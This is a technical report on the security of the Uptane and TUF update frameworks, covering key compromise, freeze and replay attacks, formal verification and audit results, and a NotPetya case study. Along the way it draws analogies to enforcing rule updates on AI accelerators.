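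### Full and partial verification

The checks in this example are called *full verification*. They involve eight metadata files, four from each repository, plus any delegated targets files. Every Primary must do full verification, and Secondaries should if they can.

*Partial verification* is for Secondaries that are too weak for full verification. The ECU checks only the Director's targets file. It confirms that the file has a valid signature and has not expired, that its version number has not gone down, and that it contains no delegations or repeated ECUs. It then compares the software's hashes with those in the file. This takes one signature check per update instead of many. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for all ECUs whose failure could endanger the vehicle. They say carmakers should not remotely update ECUs that can do neither full nor partial verification.

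An attacker who has stolen only the Director's targets key can install any software on ECUs that do partial verification, provided they can also send messages on the right internal network of the car. They sign a targets file that contains the malware's hash, and the ECU has nothing to check the file against. They can also install an old version with a known flaw by giving it a high release counter.

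The Primary normally prevents this because it would not find the file in the Image repository and so would not pass it on. The thief therefore has to take over the Primary or reach the internal network another way, such as through the diagnostic port or another hacked ECU. Uptane does not require ECUs to authenticate each other's messages, so a thief on the network could pose as the Primary. The stolen key works against every vehicle that uses that Director, but the thief also needs access to each one.

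On ECUs that do full verification, the thief can't install malware, because the Image repository's offline keys have not signed it. But they could, for example, tell the brake controller to install any file that the Image repository still lists for that model, as long as the file's release counter is not lower than the current one. By choosing incompatible files for different ECUs, they could make the car malfunction.

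A thief who also controls the car's connection can do this without the Director's snapshot and timestamp keys, because Uptane, like the current TUF specification, does not require the snapshot to contain the targets file's hash. A thief who stole the key by breaking into the Director's server would probably have all three online keys anyway. According to the Uptane guide, requiring several online keys for these roles would add no security, because an intruder could use all of them.

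Carmakers can limit the thief's choices with information that the offline keys have signed:

- Raising the release counter whenever a version fixes a serious flaw stops the thief from reinstalling the flawed one. The guide advises against leaving all counters the same, although that would make it easier for the carmaker to return to an older version after a bad update.
- Removing obsolete files from the Image repository's targets file has a similar effect. A car that has been offline for a long time may need one of those files as an intermediate step, though.
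- Listing dependencies and conflicts in the Image repository lets ECUs reject a dangerous combination. By default only the Director checks for these, so an intruder there can ignore them.

Some carmakers may also want the Director to send settings that nobody can sign in advance, such as a command to switch on a feature in one car. The guide permits this, but ECUs can't check such settings against the Image repository, so an attacker who steals the Director's key could change them even on ECUs that do full verification. The guide recommends sending settings for security-critical ECUs through the Image repository. That would also be safer for rule updates on AI accelerators, where a changed setting could be as harmful as malware.

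### Replacing stolen keys

When a carmaker discovers that an intruder has obtained the Director's online keys, it uses the offline root keys to sign a new root file that replaces the stolen keys. ECUs that do full verification can receive this file over the air. ECUs that do partial verification ignore root files, so they continue to accept signatures made with a stolen key.

The carmaker can send such an ECU new software containing the new root metadata, but the ECU would check that software with the old key, which the thief also has. The Uptane standard offers a better solution for ECUs that can do a little more work. They check the Director's root file before the targets file. For all other ECUs, the guide suggests that owners take their cars to a dealership, where staff can inspect the vehicle and replace the metadata by hand. It recommends this even for cars whose ECUs all do full verification,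 since an attacker may already have installed something harmful.

A car fetches the Image repository's metadata only if the Director has something new for it to install, so a car with no pending updates would not learn that the carmaker had replaced that repository's root keys. The guide's remedy is to send at least one ECU a dummy update that changes only a version number.

### How an ECU knows the time

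Many ECUs have no reliable clock to check expiry dates against, so the 2016 paper added a time server. Each ECU sends a random number to the server through the Primary. The server signs the current time together with that number, and the ECU verifies the signature. An attacker can't replay an old answer, because it would contain the wrong number.

Version 2.0.0 of the standard, released in January 2022, dropped this server and lets carmakers use any secure source of time. The Uptane guide recommends the internet's standard time protocol, NTP, with its security extension. It advises against GPS because attackers often fake the unprotected civilian signals.

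An attacker who steals the time source's key can send a car the wrong time. A date far in the future makes all metadata seem expired, so the car can't install updates. An old date makes expired metadata seem current, which allows a freeze attack. ECUs reject any time earlier than the last one they accepted from the same key, so the attacker can keep an ECU's clock from advancing but can't set it back.

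To recover, the carmaker lists a new time key in the Director's root file. Each ECU that finds the new key resets its clock to zero or another safely early date, because a false future date would otherwise make it reject the correct time. ECUs that do partial verification get the new time key from the Director's targets file instead. A thief with the Director's targets key could therefore also give these ECUs a false time source.

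Frequent time checks can wear out an ECU's memory. A chip that survives 10,000 writes to the same place would last about 27 years if it stored the time once a day, but only 14 months if it stored it every hour. The guide says that an ECU should still start its installed software after the metadata has expired, so the car can be driven even though it can't update. It therefore says that checking the time during each update is enough.

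### What an attacker gains from each repository

The following table assumes that the Image repository keeps its snapshot and timestamp keys online, as the guide recommends for most carmakers, and all its other keys offline.

| The attacker controls | ECUs with full verification | ECUs with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Only the car's connection | Can block updates | Can block updates |
| The Image repository's server | Can block updates | Can block updates, because the Primary rejects them |
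| The Director's server | Can hide updates and install incompatible genuine files | The same, and malware with access to the car's internal network |
| Both servers | The same as with the Director, and can mix targets files from different dates | The same as with the Director's server alone |
| Both servers and one supplier's offline keys | Can install malware on that supplier's ECUs | Can install malware on that supplier's ECUs without access to the internal network |

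Kuppusamy and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attacker who breaks into both servers still can't install malware on ECUs that do full verification, because the keys that sign the files are on neither server. The standard itself assumes a weaker attacker, who may control either repository but not both. An attacker who controlled both servers and had the keys of the Image repository's root role could install malware on any ECU.

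An intruder who controls only the Director can hide updates for a long time. If the Director's targets file lists nothing new, the Primary normally stops there without checking the Image repository. With the Director's three online keys, the intruder could sign new metadata listing no updates for each car every day until the Director's root file expires. The guide gives one year as an example of a suitable lifetime for that file. The cars' version reports would show that they were out of date, but the reports go to the server that the intruder controls. The carmaker could notice the missing updates only if it compared the reports with its update plans on another system.

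An attacker who steals only the Image repository's offline keys should gain little, since the Director would not list the malicious file. But the guide calls such a theft much more serious than a compromise of the Director, and warns that the thief could change files without anyone noticing. This could be because carmakers usually add the same deliveries to both repositories. The 2018 article by Kuppusamy and colleagues describes how a thief with a supplier's keys could send the carmaker a malicious update with valid signatures, which the carmaker would then add to both repositories. The carmaker would discover the fraud if it confirmed the hashes with the supplier by video call, unless the attacker had also tampered with the supplier's copy.

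Requiring two repositories to agree helps only if their contents and keys are separate. In an ordinary Uptane system, the same carmaker owns both repositories, so a corrupt manager or a court order could compromise both. The standard also excludes some attacks from its scope, including malware that a supplier has unknowingly signed and physical tampering with ECUs outside the vehicle.

### Current version and users

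The first official version of the Uptane standard appeared in July 2019. The latest release on Uptane's list is version 2.1.0, from June 2023, which consists mostly of clarifications. The standard prescribes what the parties must check but leaves file formats to them, so two products that follow it may not work together unless their makers agree on the details.

Uptane's *Adoptions* page says several major carmakers use the design but does not name them, and describes the industry as secretive. Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source operating system for cars, includes Uptane through a program called aktualizr. Carmakers can also buy it as part of commercial update services, such as HERE's OTA Connect and Airbiquity's OTAmatic. Autocar Pro's *Here Technologies joins Uptane Alliance for secure OTA* reports that every OTA Connect installation includes Uptane and that carmakers use the service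 to update vehicles on the road.

Some Uptane users are outside the car industry. Torizon offers Uptane as a service for industrial Linux devices. Another company on Uptane's list uses a version of aktualizr without the Uptane checks, for customers who want TUF's protection but find two repositories too complicated.

### Updates that depend on place or on a government

The Uptane guide describes how a carmaker could send maps, traffic notices or local rules of the road only to vehicles in a certain area. The car adds its position to the vehicle version manifest. The Image repository's metadata specifies which area each file is for, and the Director selects the files that match. Since the car may have moved, it can check its position again before installing the update and cancel if it has left the area.

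This arrangement depends on the car reporting its true position. The guide gives a GPS sensor as one example of how a car could find its position, although it rejects GPS as a source of time because the signals can be faked. An owner could also fake them to avoid a local rule.

The guide also considers updates from government agencies, such as new rules of the road at a border or a diversion around a flood. These resemble rule updates for AI accelerators, because someone other than the maker or the owner decides what the machine may do. The guide says government updates would probably require additional repositories or a different way of managing keys. It asks whether an agency would send its commands from one central server or whether each carmaker would have to run a second Director for it. It also asks whether a moving car that receives such a command should let the driver pull over, slow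 to below 25 miles per hour, or stop wherever it is.

Uptane answers none of these questions. According to the guide, the project would rather wait for two international standards groups, ISO 204 and IEEE 1609, which were considering government updates when the guide was published.

Uptane lets the manager of a large fleet, such as a rental company or an army, run its own Director in place of the carmaker's and fully control which approved files its vehicles install. Alternatively, vehicles can require the agreement of three repositories: the carmaker's Image repository, the carmaker's Director and the fleet's Director. An intruder in one Director then can't choose a dangerous combination of files, but either the carmaker or the fleet manager can block every update by refusing to sign. ECUs that do partial verification may be able to check only one signature, in which case they have to rely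 on one of the two Directors.

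## What tests and live deployments of the two frameworks have found

Researchers have tested Uptane by searching mathematical models of the standard for attacks and by attacking a working copy of the software. Auditors have also examined the main Python library for TUF. Separating the signing keys mostly worked as the designers intended. Many of the weaknesses came from gaps in the written instructions, especially about what a device should do when it can't get the current time, and from protections that are optional for carmakers.

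### A formal analysis of Uptane

*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of Uptane. The model describes in logic what each participant can do at each step, so that a program can search all possible sequences for harmful ones. It has about 2,000 lines and covers the two repositories and a car with one Primary and two Secondaries. The Secondaries do only partial verification, so the results provide little evidence about ECUs that do full verification.

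The researchers checked eight properties. Four concern single ECUs, which should accept only the latest targets file, never go back to an older version, never install an attacker's software, and never install software meant for other hardware. Two concern combinations of files. No targets file should list incompatible files for the ECUs to install (a mix-and-match attack), and the files actually installed should always be compatible. The paper calls incompatible installed files *mixed bundles*, which an attacker can cause by, for example, letting an update reach only some of the ECUs. The last two properties require the Director to accept only the latest vehicle version manifest and never a forged one. Lorch and colleagues left out secrecy and attacks that block updates because Uptane's guarantees cover neither.

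They ran the model with no attacker and with eight kinds of attacker. The weakest can read, change, insert and drop messages outside the vehicle. Others can also do this on the vehicle's internal network, and some hold stolen keys.

The analysis used two programs, Tamarin and Kind 2. Tamarin, which assumes that nobody can break the cryptography, determined whether an attacker could forge each kind of message or only replay it. For instance, an attacker with the Director's keys can't get a forged targets file past the Primary, but can forge one on the link from the Primary to a Secondary. Kind 2 then searched the full model, giving the attacker exactly these abilities on each connection. For each property, it returned either a sequence of steps that broke it or a proof that none existed.

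The researchers varied four of Uptane's optional protections. Checking every combination would have taken 9 × 8 × 2⁴ = 1,152 searches, but Kind 2 can find the smallest set of protections whose absence allows an attack, so 72 were enough. Of these, 69 gave an answer. On an Apple laptop chip with 16 GB of memory, finding an attack took about two and a half minutes on average, and proving that none existed took nearly eight. An earlier analysis by Ioana Boureanu used servers with 400 GB of memory, and some of its proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished.

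The speed came mostly from merging the nine steps of a verification cycle into one. Lorch and colleagues proved that, for these eight properties, merging the steps neither hid real attacks nor created false ones.

The following table gives the results when all four optional protections are switched on.

| What the attacker has | Attacks found | Attacks proved impossible in the model | No answer |
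|---|---|---|---|
| Connections outside the vehicle | Freeze, manifest replay | Rollback, malicious software, forged manifest, mix-and-match, mixed bundles, wrong hardware | None |
| Connections outside and inside the vehicle | Freeze, manifest replay, mixed bundles | Malicious software, forged manifest, mix-and-match | Rollback, wrong hardware |
| Both, and the Director's keys | All except a forged manifest | Forged manifest | None |
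| Both, the Director's keys, and some or all of the Image repository's | All except a forged manifest | Forged manifest | None |
| Connections outside the vehicle, and the Primary's signing key | Freeze, manifest replay, forged manifest | Rollback, malicious software, mix-and-match, mixed bundles | Wrong hardware |

Even on these weak ECUs, an attacker with access to the car's network could not install malicious software without stolen keys. An attacker who also had the Director's keys could install it, whether or not they had stolen the Image repository's keys too.

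The remaining attacker corrupts the software before it reaches the repositories. This attack broke every property except the one about replayed manifests. Uptane doesn't claim to prevent such attacks, and the researchers included the case mainly to check that the model behaved sensibly.

The proofs apply only to the model, which leaves out delegations, so they don't show what happens when a thief has one supplier's keys. To make Tamarin finish, the researchers also sometimes let each rule in the model apply only once or twice, so the analysis could have missed an ability that an attacker gains through a longer exchange. The paper's results table lists 17 proofs against attackers and three searches without an answer, which fits the total of 69 out of 72, but the text gives 14 and six.

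### Attacks that need no stolen keys

The freeze attack in the table works because an ECU learns the time from messages that an attacker can block. Suppose a brake controller runs version 6 and the carmaker has released version 7. The attacker blocks every message that carries the current time and replays the last targets file from before the release. The file passes the version check because its version number has not gone down, and it passes the expiry check because the ECU's clock stopped before the file's expiry date.

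The standard recommends that an ECU abort the update if metadata or software fails a check, but it makes no such recommendation for a missing or invalid time message. Uptane's deployment guide contradicts itself, since one passage has the Primary continue with its old time and another requires all ECUs to abort. A car built according to the first passage would be vulnerable to the attack. According to Lorch and colleagues, Uptane's designers had assumed that a freeze attack required the Director's keys and some of the Image repository's.

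An accelerator that requests the time from an outside server could have the same weakness, because the accelerator's operator controls the network and could drop the server's replies.

A second attack uses old reports from the car. The changing number in each report is supposed to prevent this, but the Director only checks whether it has received the number before. An attacker can intercept a report before it reaches the Director and deliver it in a later update cycle. Because the number is still unused and the signatures are valid, the Director accepts the report and may choose updates for software that the car no longer runs.

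When the researchers blocked this attack in the model, Kind 2 found another version, in which an attacker on the internal network withholds one ECU's report and inserts it later. The Primary doesn't check the reports it collects, so it signs a manifest that combines reports from different dates.

Repositories should give each new metadata file a higher version number and include release counters for the software in targets files. Both protections are optional, and they matter most in combination. If a carmaker omits both, an attacker with no keys can freeze an ECU's clock over several update cycles, wait until someone discovers a flaw in an older version, and then replay the targets file for that version. The ECU accepts the rollback because the version number hasn't changed and there is no release counter. A carmaker might omit both protections if it considers two versions equivalent and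 wants to switch freely between them.

Another option is for the Director to check the signatures on manifests. Without that check, anyone who controls the car's connection can forge a manifest for the car.

Lorch and colleagues count six new vulnerabilities and five known ones. Going by their list, three of the new ones are new attacks: the two replays of reports and the rollback that depends on missing protections. The other three are known attacks that need fewer stolen keys than earlier work had assumed.

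The body that maintains the Uptane standard confirmed all six and began working with the researchers on changes to the standard and the guide. By the time the paper appeared, version 2.1 of the standard had dealt with both replay attacks, and there was an open GitHub issue about the freeze attack. The paper also gives 2.1 as the version it analysed, so it is not entirely clear which text the model was based on.

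### Attacks on a working copy

A model can reveal errors in a design but not whether programmers have followed it. In *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates*, Mahmood, Nguyen and Shaikh (2022) attacked Uptane's reference implementation, a demonstration version of the software. Two Raspberry Pi computers stood in for the Primary and a Secondary, one laptop ran the repositories, and another carried out the attacks.

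They began with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which identified 53 threats from a diagram of the system. For selected threats, and a few known attacks on update systems, they drew *attack trees*. The top of each tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are the actions that lead to it. A program turned the trees into 15 test cases and ran them. The software failed seven:

- Anyone could download firmware from both repositories without logging in, and could read the traffic between the servers and the car, which was not encrypted (two cases).
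- Floods of requests stopped the Director, the Image repository, the Primary and the time server (four cases).
- An attacker with valid keys for both repositories could deliver malicious firmware (one case).

Only the last failure let an attacker change the car's software. It follows from the design, because no signature check can detect an attacker who has all the necessary keys. When Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker valid keys for just one repository, the Primary detected that the two repositories disagreed and skipped the update, whichever repository's keys the attacker had.

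The software also passed both endless data tests. When the testers added data to the end of a firmware file, the Primary downloaded only the length stated in the metadata. When they inserted data elsewhere in the file, the hash no longer matched and the Primary rejected the file. The Primary also rejected an old timestamp file that the testers had put on both repositories to attempt a rollback.

The mix-and-match result is weaker evidence. The testers replaced a firmware file with an older one but left the current metadata in place, so the Primary only had to detect a wrong hash. A harder test would have given it several correctly signed files that did not belong together.

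Attack trees contain only attacks that somebody has thought of. Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid this limit in *A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems* (2023) by generating tests from a formal model. They described Uptane in CSP, a language for modelling programs that run at the same time, and replaced the model's network with one of several attackers, which could listen to messages, block them, edit them, send a false "up to date" reply, or replay an old update. The checking program FDR4 then listed every point at which each attack succeeded in the model.

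This produced 23 test cases, none of them for a freeze attack, because the model contained a working expiry check. A real product might lack that check, so the researchers removed it from a copy of the model, which gave them two more cases to try on the real software.

| Attack | Test cases | Result on the reference implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to messages | 18 | Succeeded |
| Blocking messages | 1 | Succeeded |
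| Editing the update with stolen keys | 2 | Succeeded |
| Sending a false "up to date" reply | 2 | Failed |
| Replaying an old update | 2 | Failed |

The attacks succeeded in 21 of the 25 cases, but this figure overstates the software's weakness. The 18 listening cases involved different messages on the same unencrypted network, and one practical test covered them all. Editing worked only when the attacker had keys for both repositories' targets files. The false reply failed because the implementation differed from the specification as Kirk and colleagues had modelled it, which they considered an improvement.

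The failed freeze attack by Kirk and colleagues doesn't contradict the one that Lorch and colleagues found in the standard. Kirk and colleagues left the time server out of their model, and the steps they list for the practical test replace the update and its metadata but not the time messages. The ECU therefore still had a reliable clock and recognised the old update as expired. Their model also covered only one update cycle, because running time grew exponentially with the number of cycles, so it could not have found an attack that withholds a report in one cycle and delivers it in the next.

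When Mahmood and colleagues flooded the time server, the Primary waited indefinitely for an answer because it had no timeout. The car did not accept expired metadata, but it also stopped updating. An engineer who adds a timeout has to choose what the Primary does after it. If the Primary continues with its old time, it is open to the freeze attack. If it aborts, anyone who can block the time messages can block updates. The car keeps its old software in either case, but aborting lets the Primary record an error, which somebody may notice.

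These tests are weak evidence about cars on the road. The reference implementation follows an obsolete version of the standard and is no longer mentioned on Uptane's website. In 2024, Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test instead. They report that the implementation in Automotive Grade Linux omits core parts of the standard, including some metadata checks. Carmakers who use Automotive Grade Linux can't assume that the published proofs apply to their vehicles.

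### The 2022 audit of TUF's Python library

TUF's reference implementation, python-tuf, is written in Python. In August 2022, four testers from the security company X41 spent 18 working days examining version 2.0.0 and the specification. In *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework*, Sesterhenn, Gommans and colleagues (2022) reported one medium-severity vulnerability, three low-severity vulnerabilities and eight lesser issues. They rated the project's security as highly mature.

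The medium-severity problem was in an example for new users. The example created private key files that every user of the computer could read on most Linux systems. Someone with an ordinary account on a shared server could have copied the keys and signed false updates.

One of the low-severity problems let an attacker without keys delay an update. When Python's standard tool for reading JSON, the text format of TUF metadata, read a very long number, doubling the number's length roughly quadrupled the time, from 3.6 seconds for 1 MiB to 14.1 seconds for 2 MiB and 57.9 seconds for 4 MiB. A metadata file could be as large as 5 million bytes, enough to occupy a modern computer for about two minutes. The library has to read a file before it can check the signature, so the attacker could insert such a number into every file that a device downloads. TUF's size limits stop endless data attacks, but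 they did not stop this one because the harmful file was within the limit. The testers worried that users would lose patience and cancel the update.

The other two low-severity problems were in how the project released its own software. Developers used a script that built the library on their own computer, compared the result with the published files and then signed it. But the comparison could treat files with different contents as equal if they had the same type, size and modification time. The script also fetched the source code from GitHub, the site that hosts the project, without verifying it. An attacker who had taken over the project's GitHub repository could have changed both the source code and the published files, and the developers would have signed the result. The project told the auditors that it trusted GitHub completely.

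PyPI could store these signatures, but in 2022 pip, Python's standard installation tool, did not verify them by default. People who installed python-tuf in the usual way therefore did not get the kind of protection that the library provides.

The audit also found an unclear instruction in the specification. If a device receives a root file with the same version number as the one it has, it should discard the new file and "proceed" with the update, but the specification did not say which step came next. A programmer who guessed wrong could skip the check for an expired root file, or create an endless loop that an attacker without keys could trigger. The Python library appeared to choose the right step, but anyone writing another library would have had to work it out.

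Differences between TUF libraries can be serious. Some versions of go-tuf accepted a threshold of zero, but Sesterhenn and colleagues reported no similar flaw when they tried invalid thresholds on the Python library. A device maker therefore needs to test the particular TUF library it installs, including with files that no legitimate repository would produce.

Two of the lesser issues matter for devices with long lives. The specification requires the hash function SHA-256 in several places and has no simple way to replace it. The auditors considered the function secure for the foreseeable future but noted that some users might need other algorithms, for instance to resist quantum computers or comply with national law. The specification also did not say when a maker or user may delete old files. Deleting everything older than a certain date could break the chain of root files that a device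 needs after a long time in storage.

### Keeping signed files from expiring

A maker can accidentally stop its own updates by failing to renew a signed file before it expires. Sigstore's post on TUF warns that many projects have had trouble after letting keys or certificates expire. It recommends sending an alert for every failed renewal and scheduling renewals early enough that staff would have to miss several alerts before anything stopped working.

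Suppose timestamps are valid for seven days and the server signs a new one every two days. If the server breaks down just after signing, the renewals on days 2, 4 and 6 fail before the last timestamp expires on day 7. The staff get three alerts and have five days after the first one to repair the server. If the server signed only once every seven days, the first alert would come when the devices were already reporting errors.

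Expiry dates also help with key management. If an everyday signing key is valid for only a short time, the maker can let a lost or stolen key expire instead of telling every device to reject it. This is convenient when some devices are hard to reach, but the root holders must meet more often to approve new keys. It also fails on a device whose clock an attacker has stopped.

### European guidance on update mechanisms

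Regulators have so far recommended the ideas behind TUF and Uptane but have not required either framework. In May 2026 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a draft *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026) for public comment. Comments were open until 10 July, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's post *Updates from Europe* (2026). The advisory is mainly for small and medium-sized manufacturers, who must provide security updates under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Following the advice does not prove compliance with the Act.

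The draft names TUF and Uptane as examples of recognised practice but does not require any particular framework. Its starting point is a simpler arrangement in which the device holds a root public key, the matching private key approves one everyday signing key, and that key signs the metadata. In ENISA's example of a thermostat, the manufacturer keeps the root key offline and uses the everyday key to sign a file that lists the firmware's hash, size, version, expiry date and rollback counter.

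ENISA's example protects against a compromised download server, as TUF does, and its root key lets the manufacturer replace the everyday key. But the everyday key authorises both an update's content and its date, so a thief who has it can sign malicious firmware with a fresh expiry date and a high counter. TUF's separate roles make this harder. ENISA acknowledges that the example is simplified and advises manufacturers whose products need more assurance to consider designs such as TUF or Uptane, with separate roles and, where appropriate, thresholds.

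Some of the draft's advice applies to every product. Devices should reject expired or replayed metadata and, where applicable, keep rollback counters in tamper-resistant storage. Manufacturers should treat download servers as untrusted, test updates before release and give devices a way to recover from a failed installation. ENISA's example of a failed installation is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers on a large scale with no attacker involved. The update came from its legitimate maker, so neither TUF nor Uptane would have had a reason to reject it.

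ENISA's draft lists configuration and policy files among the things that update channels carry, and these resemble rule updates for AI accelerators. However, the draft assumes that a device's owner benefits from its updates. It recommends automatic installation with, where appropriate, a way for users to opt out or postpone. Those options are reasonable for a thermostat, but an operator of AI accelerators could use them to avoid a limit on training compute.

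## NotPetya: malware sent from a compromised update server

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send destructive malware to the program's users. The malware, which researchers later named NotPetya, spread from those users to companies and hospitals around the world. TUF's designers planned for an attacker who takes over an update server, so the case is a fairly direct test of what the framework would have prevented.

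Ukrainian firms used M.E.Doc to send tax information to the government. *The MeDoc Connection* (2017), by security researchers at Cisco Talos who helped the vendor investigate the attack, says that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc. The vendor's chief executive said it was installed on about 1 million computers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc software installed at some 1 million computers*.

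### Three tainted updates in ten weeks

The security company ESET examined the M.E.Doc updates released in 2017 up to the attack. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that at least three of them contained a *backdoor*, hidden code that lets an outsider control a computer. These three came out on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, with four clean updates between the first and second and seven between the second and third.

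Nobody has established when the attackers first broke in. Cisco Talos had no server logs for April or May. Ukrainian police said the backdoor might date from 15 May, after someone took over a developer's computer, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian police seize computers that spread NotPetya*. But ESET found the backdoor in an update from a month earlier.

The attackers put the backdoor in the part of M.E.Doc that regularly checked for updates. The backdoor collected email passwords and the official registration number of every organisation whose accounts were on the computer, so the attackers could tell whose computer they had reached. It sent this information to M.E.Doc's own update server, hidden in what looked like ordinary update checks. The server's replies could contain commands, including one to run any program the attackers chose, so they didn't need a further update to attack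 a computer that had installed a tainted one.

The attackers seem to have tried this on 18 May with a different piece of ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment, but it infected few computers. ESET hypothesizes that the vendor had surprised the attackers by releasing a clean update the day before, which removed the backdoor from most computers.

Cisco Talos reconstructed the June attack from the server's logs. An intruder logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials, gained full control and changed the web server's settings so that it forwarded update requests to a machine the attackers controlled. The server logged its first forwarding error at 9:11 UTC and its last at 12:31, and Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those times. Microsoft separately observed M.E.Doc's updater launching the malware at around 10:30. The attackers then restored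 the original settings and, that evening, wiped their own machine.

Rascagneres and Maynor (2017) say in *Nyetya Malware & MeDoc Connection* that their team contacted the vendor a little over four hours after starting its investigation. By then the attackers had already finished.

### The damage

NotPetya looked like ransomware and demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers could not recover the files of victims who paid. It stole passwords and exploited flaws in Windows to reach other computers on connected networks, so it could infect organisations that had never used M.E.Doc.

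According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), the malware reached Heritage Valley, a group of two hospitals and 78 smaller facilities in Pennsylvania, about two hours after the attack began in Ukraine. It arrived through a connection to another infected organisation. Heritage Valley lost critical systems, including those for surgery, cardiology and radiology, for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

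FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery at its subsidiary TNT Express, and a large US drug maker spent more than $500 million. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an ESET estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies were affected. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reported estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion.

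In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The 2020 indictment accuses six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, of conspiring in this and other attacks.

### What the updater checked

The public record does not show whether the vendor signed M.E.Doc's updates or whether the updater checked signatures. ESET and Cisco Talos both examined the program's code, but neither reported on these points, and the indictment's account of NotPetya does not mention them.

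Two less direct sources contradict each other on whether there were signing keys for M.E.Doc updates. Venafi's *NotPetya Fallout* says M.E.Doc was unsigned and its web servers had no certificates to prove their identity. Venafi sells tools for managing keys and certificates, so it had a commercial interest in this explanation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software body, catalogues such attacks. Its entry *NotPetya* says the attackers "seem" to have obtained the update signing keys, but gives no evidence.

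Some evidence supports Venafi's point about certificates. Cisco Talos found that the backdoor contacted the update server over plain HTTP, which doesn't encrypt traffic or verify the server's identity. According to ESET, the backdoor's requests differed from ordinary update checks only in the extra information they carried, so the ordinary checks presumably used plain HTTP too.

However, certificates would not have stopped this attack. According to Cisco Talos, customers' computers connected to the genuine M.E.Doc server, which forwarded their requests. An intruder with full control of that server could also have used its certificate. Only a check on the update itself could have helped. Customers' computers installed the attackers' code three times, so either the updater had no effective check or the attackers could produce files that passed it. A missing check seems more likely because no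 investigator reported a stolen signing key, but the evidence is inconclusive.

### The same attack against TUF

Suppose the vendor had adopted TUF before April 2017, required two of three offline targets keys to sign each release, kept the snapshot and timestamp keys on the update server, and made M.E.Doc check every file before installing it.

On 14 April, the attackers replace a genuine file on the server with their own version. The targets file still lists the genuine file's hash, so customers' computers reject the replacement. The server's keys let the attackers sign a new snapshot and timestamp, but not a targets file that lists their version. The attempts in May and June fail for the same reason, and no computer receives the backdoor.

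TUF would have had to stop the attack at this stage. NotPetya itself arrived as a command to the backdoor, and TUF checks only updates, so on 27 June it would not have protected a computer that already had the backdoor. On a computer without the backdoor, the attackers could only have offered files that the updater would reject.

The attackers could still have delayed genuine updates. ESET's list implies 14 updates between 14 April and 22 June, or about one every five days. Since the keyholders would have signed a new targets file each time, they could have made each file valid for only two weeks. The attackers could then have hidden a new release for at most two weeks before customers' computers reported an expired file.

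Signing every release with one offline key and having the updater check the signature would have blocked the malware just as effectively as TUF, with a much simpler design. TUF's other roles would have helped mainly by limiting the delay and by letting the vendor replace keys afterwards.

Frequent releases would also have made it harder to keep the keys offline. Staff who need a key 14 times in ten weeks may leave it plugged into a computer on the office network. Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had access to much of the vendor's network and many of its systems. The attackers could have used a key on any of those machines without copying it, as the intruder at Red Hat did. Requiring two keys would not have helped if the attackers controlled both keyholders' computers.

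The updater would also have needed protection. The attackers hid their code in the function that checked for updates, which the vendor could change through an ordinary update. A single malicious version that got through could have switched off TUF's checks for all later versions. An AI accelerator would have the same weakness if a rule update could change the code that verifies rule updates.

### If the attackers had changed the source code

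TUF would not have helped if the attackers had added the backdoor before the keyholders signed. ESET thought it very unlikely that the attackers could have written the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code, and the indictment alleges that they had access to that code. ESET's argument is not conclusive, because the attackers could have run any customer's copy through a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs readable code from a finished program. ESET's own researchers used one to read the backdoored file.

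Being able to read the source code also doesn't mean being able to change what the vendor builds. If the attackers had put the backdoor in the vendor's main copy of the code, the seven updates after 15 May would probably have contained it too. The indictment describes them modifying update files and publishing them on the server. *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, from the US intelligence director's office (ODNI), likewise classes NotPetya as an attack on the infrastructure that delivers software. Offline signing would therefore probably have stopped the method the attackers used.

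But the attackers might have chosen another method if that one had failed. They had at least ten weeks and, by the end, wide access to the vendor's systems. They could have looked for a way to change the source code just before a release, so that the vendor's staff would sign the altered software.

| What the attackers control | Evidence that they had it | What they could do under TUF |
|---|---|---|
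| The update server and its online keys | Logs show full control of the server on 27 June | Delay updates for up to two weeks |
| The server and two targets keys | CNCF suggests they had signing keys, without evidence | Install malware until customers receive replacement keys |
| The source code or the build system | The indictment alleges access to the code, but not that they changed the vendor's main copy | Install malware with genuine signatures |

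Even in the worst case, TUF would have helped somewhat with recovery. Fortune (2017) reported that police seized the vendor's servers on 4 July, while its owners still denied having sent a malicious update. Three days later the chief executive gave the police a new version that removed the backdoor, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc developer issues safe update* (2017). Customers then had to decide whether to trust another update from the same company. If the root keys had stayed safe offline, the vendor could have replaced its other keys and signed the new version, and customers could have verified it whichever server it came from. This would have worked only on computers where the backdoor had not already tampered with the updater.

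### One channel for a whole sector

A firm could protect its own network well and still receive the backdoor from M.E.Doc. So many businesses filed their taxes through the program that a break-in at its vendor became a national emergency. Rascagneres and Maynor found that breaking into the vendor's servers "would be trivial" in several ways. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said the company had ignored repeated warnings, according to SC Media's *Ukrainian police seize M.E. Docs servers as part of NotPetya investigation*.

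A channel for rule updates to AI chips could be even more concentrated, since a law might require every accelerator of a certain type to accept the updates. If the chips applied whatever rules the server sent, one intruder could shut down a country's accelerators or remove their limits within hours. The intruder would not need self-spreading malware, because the channel would already reach every chip.

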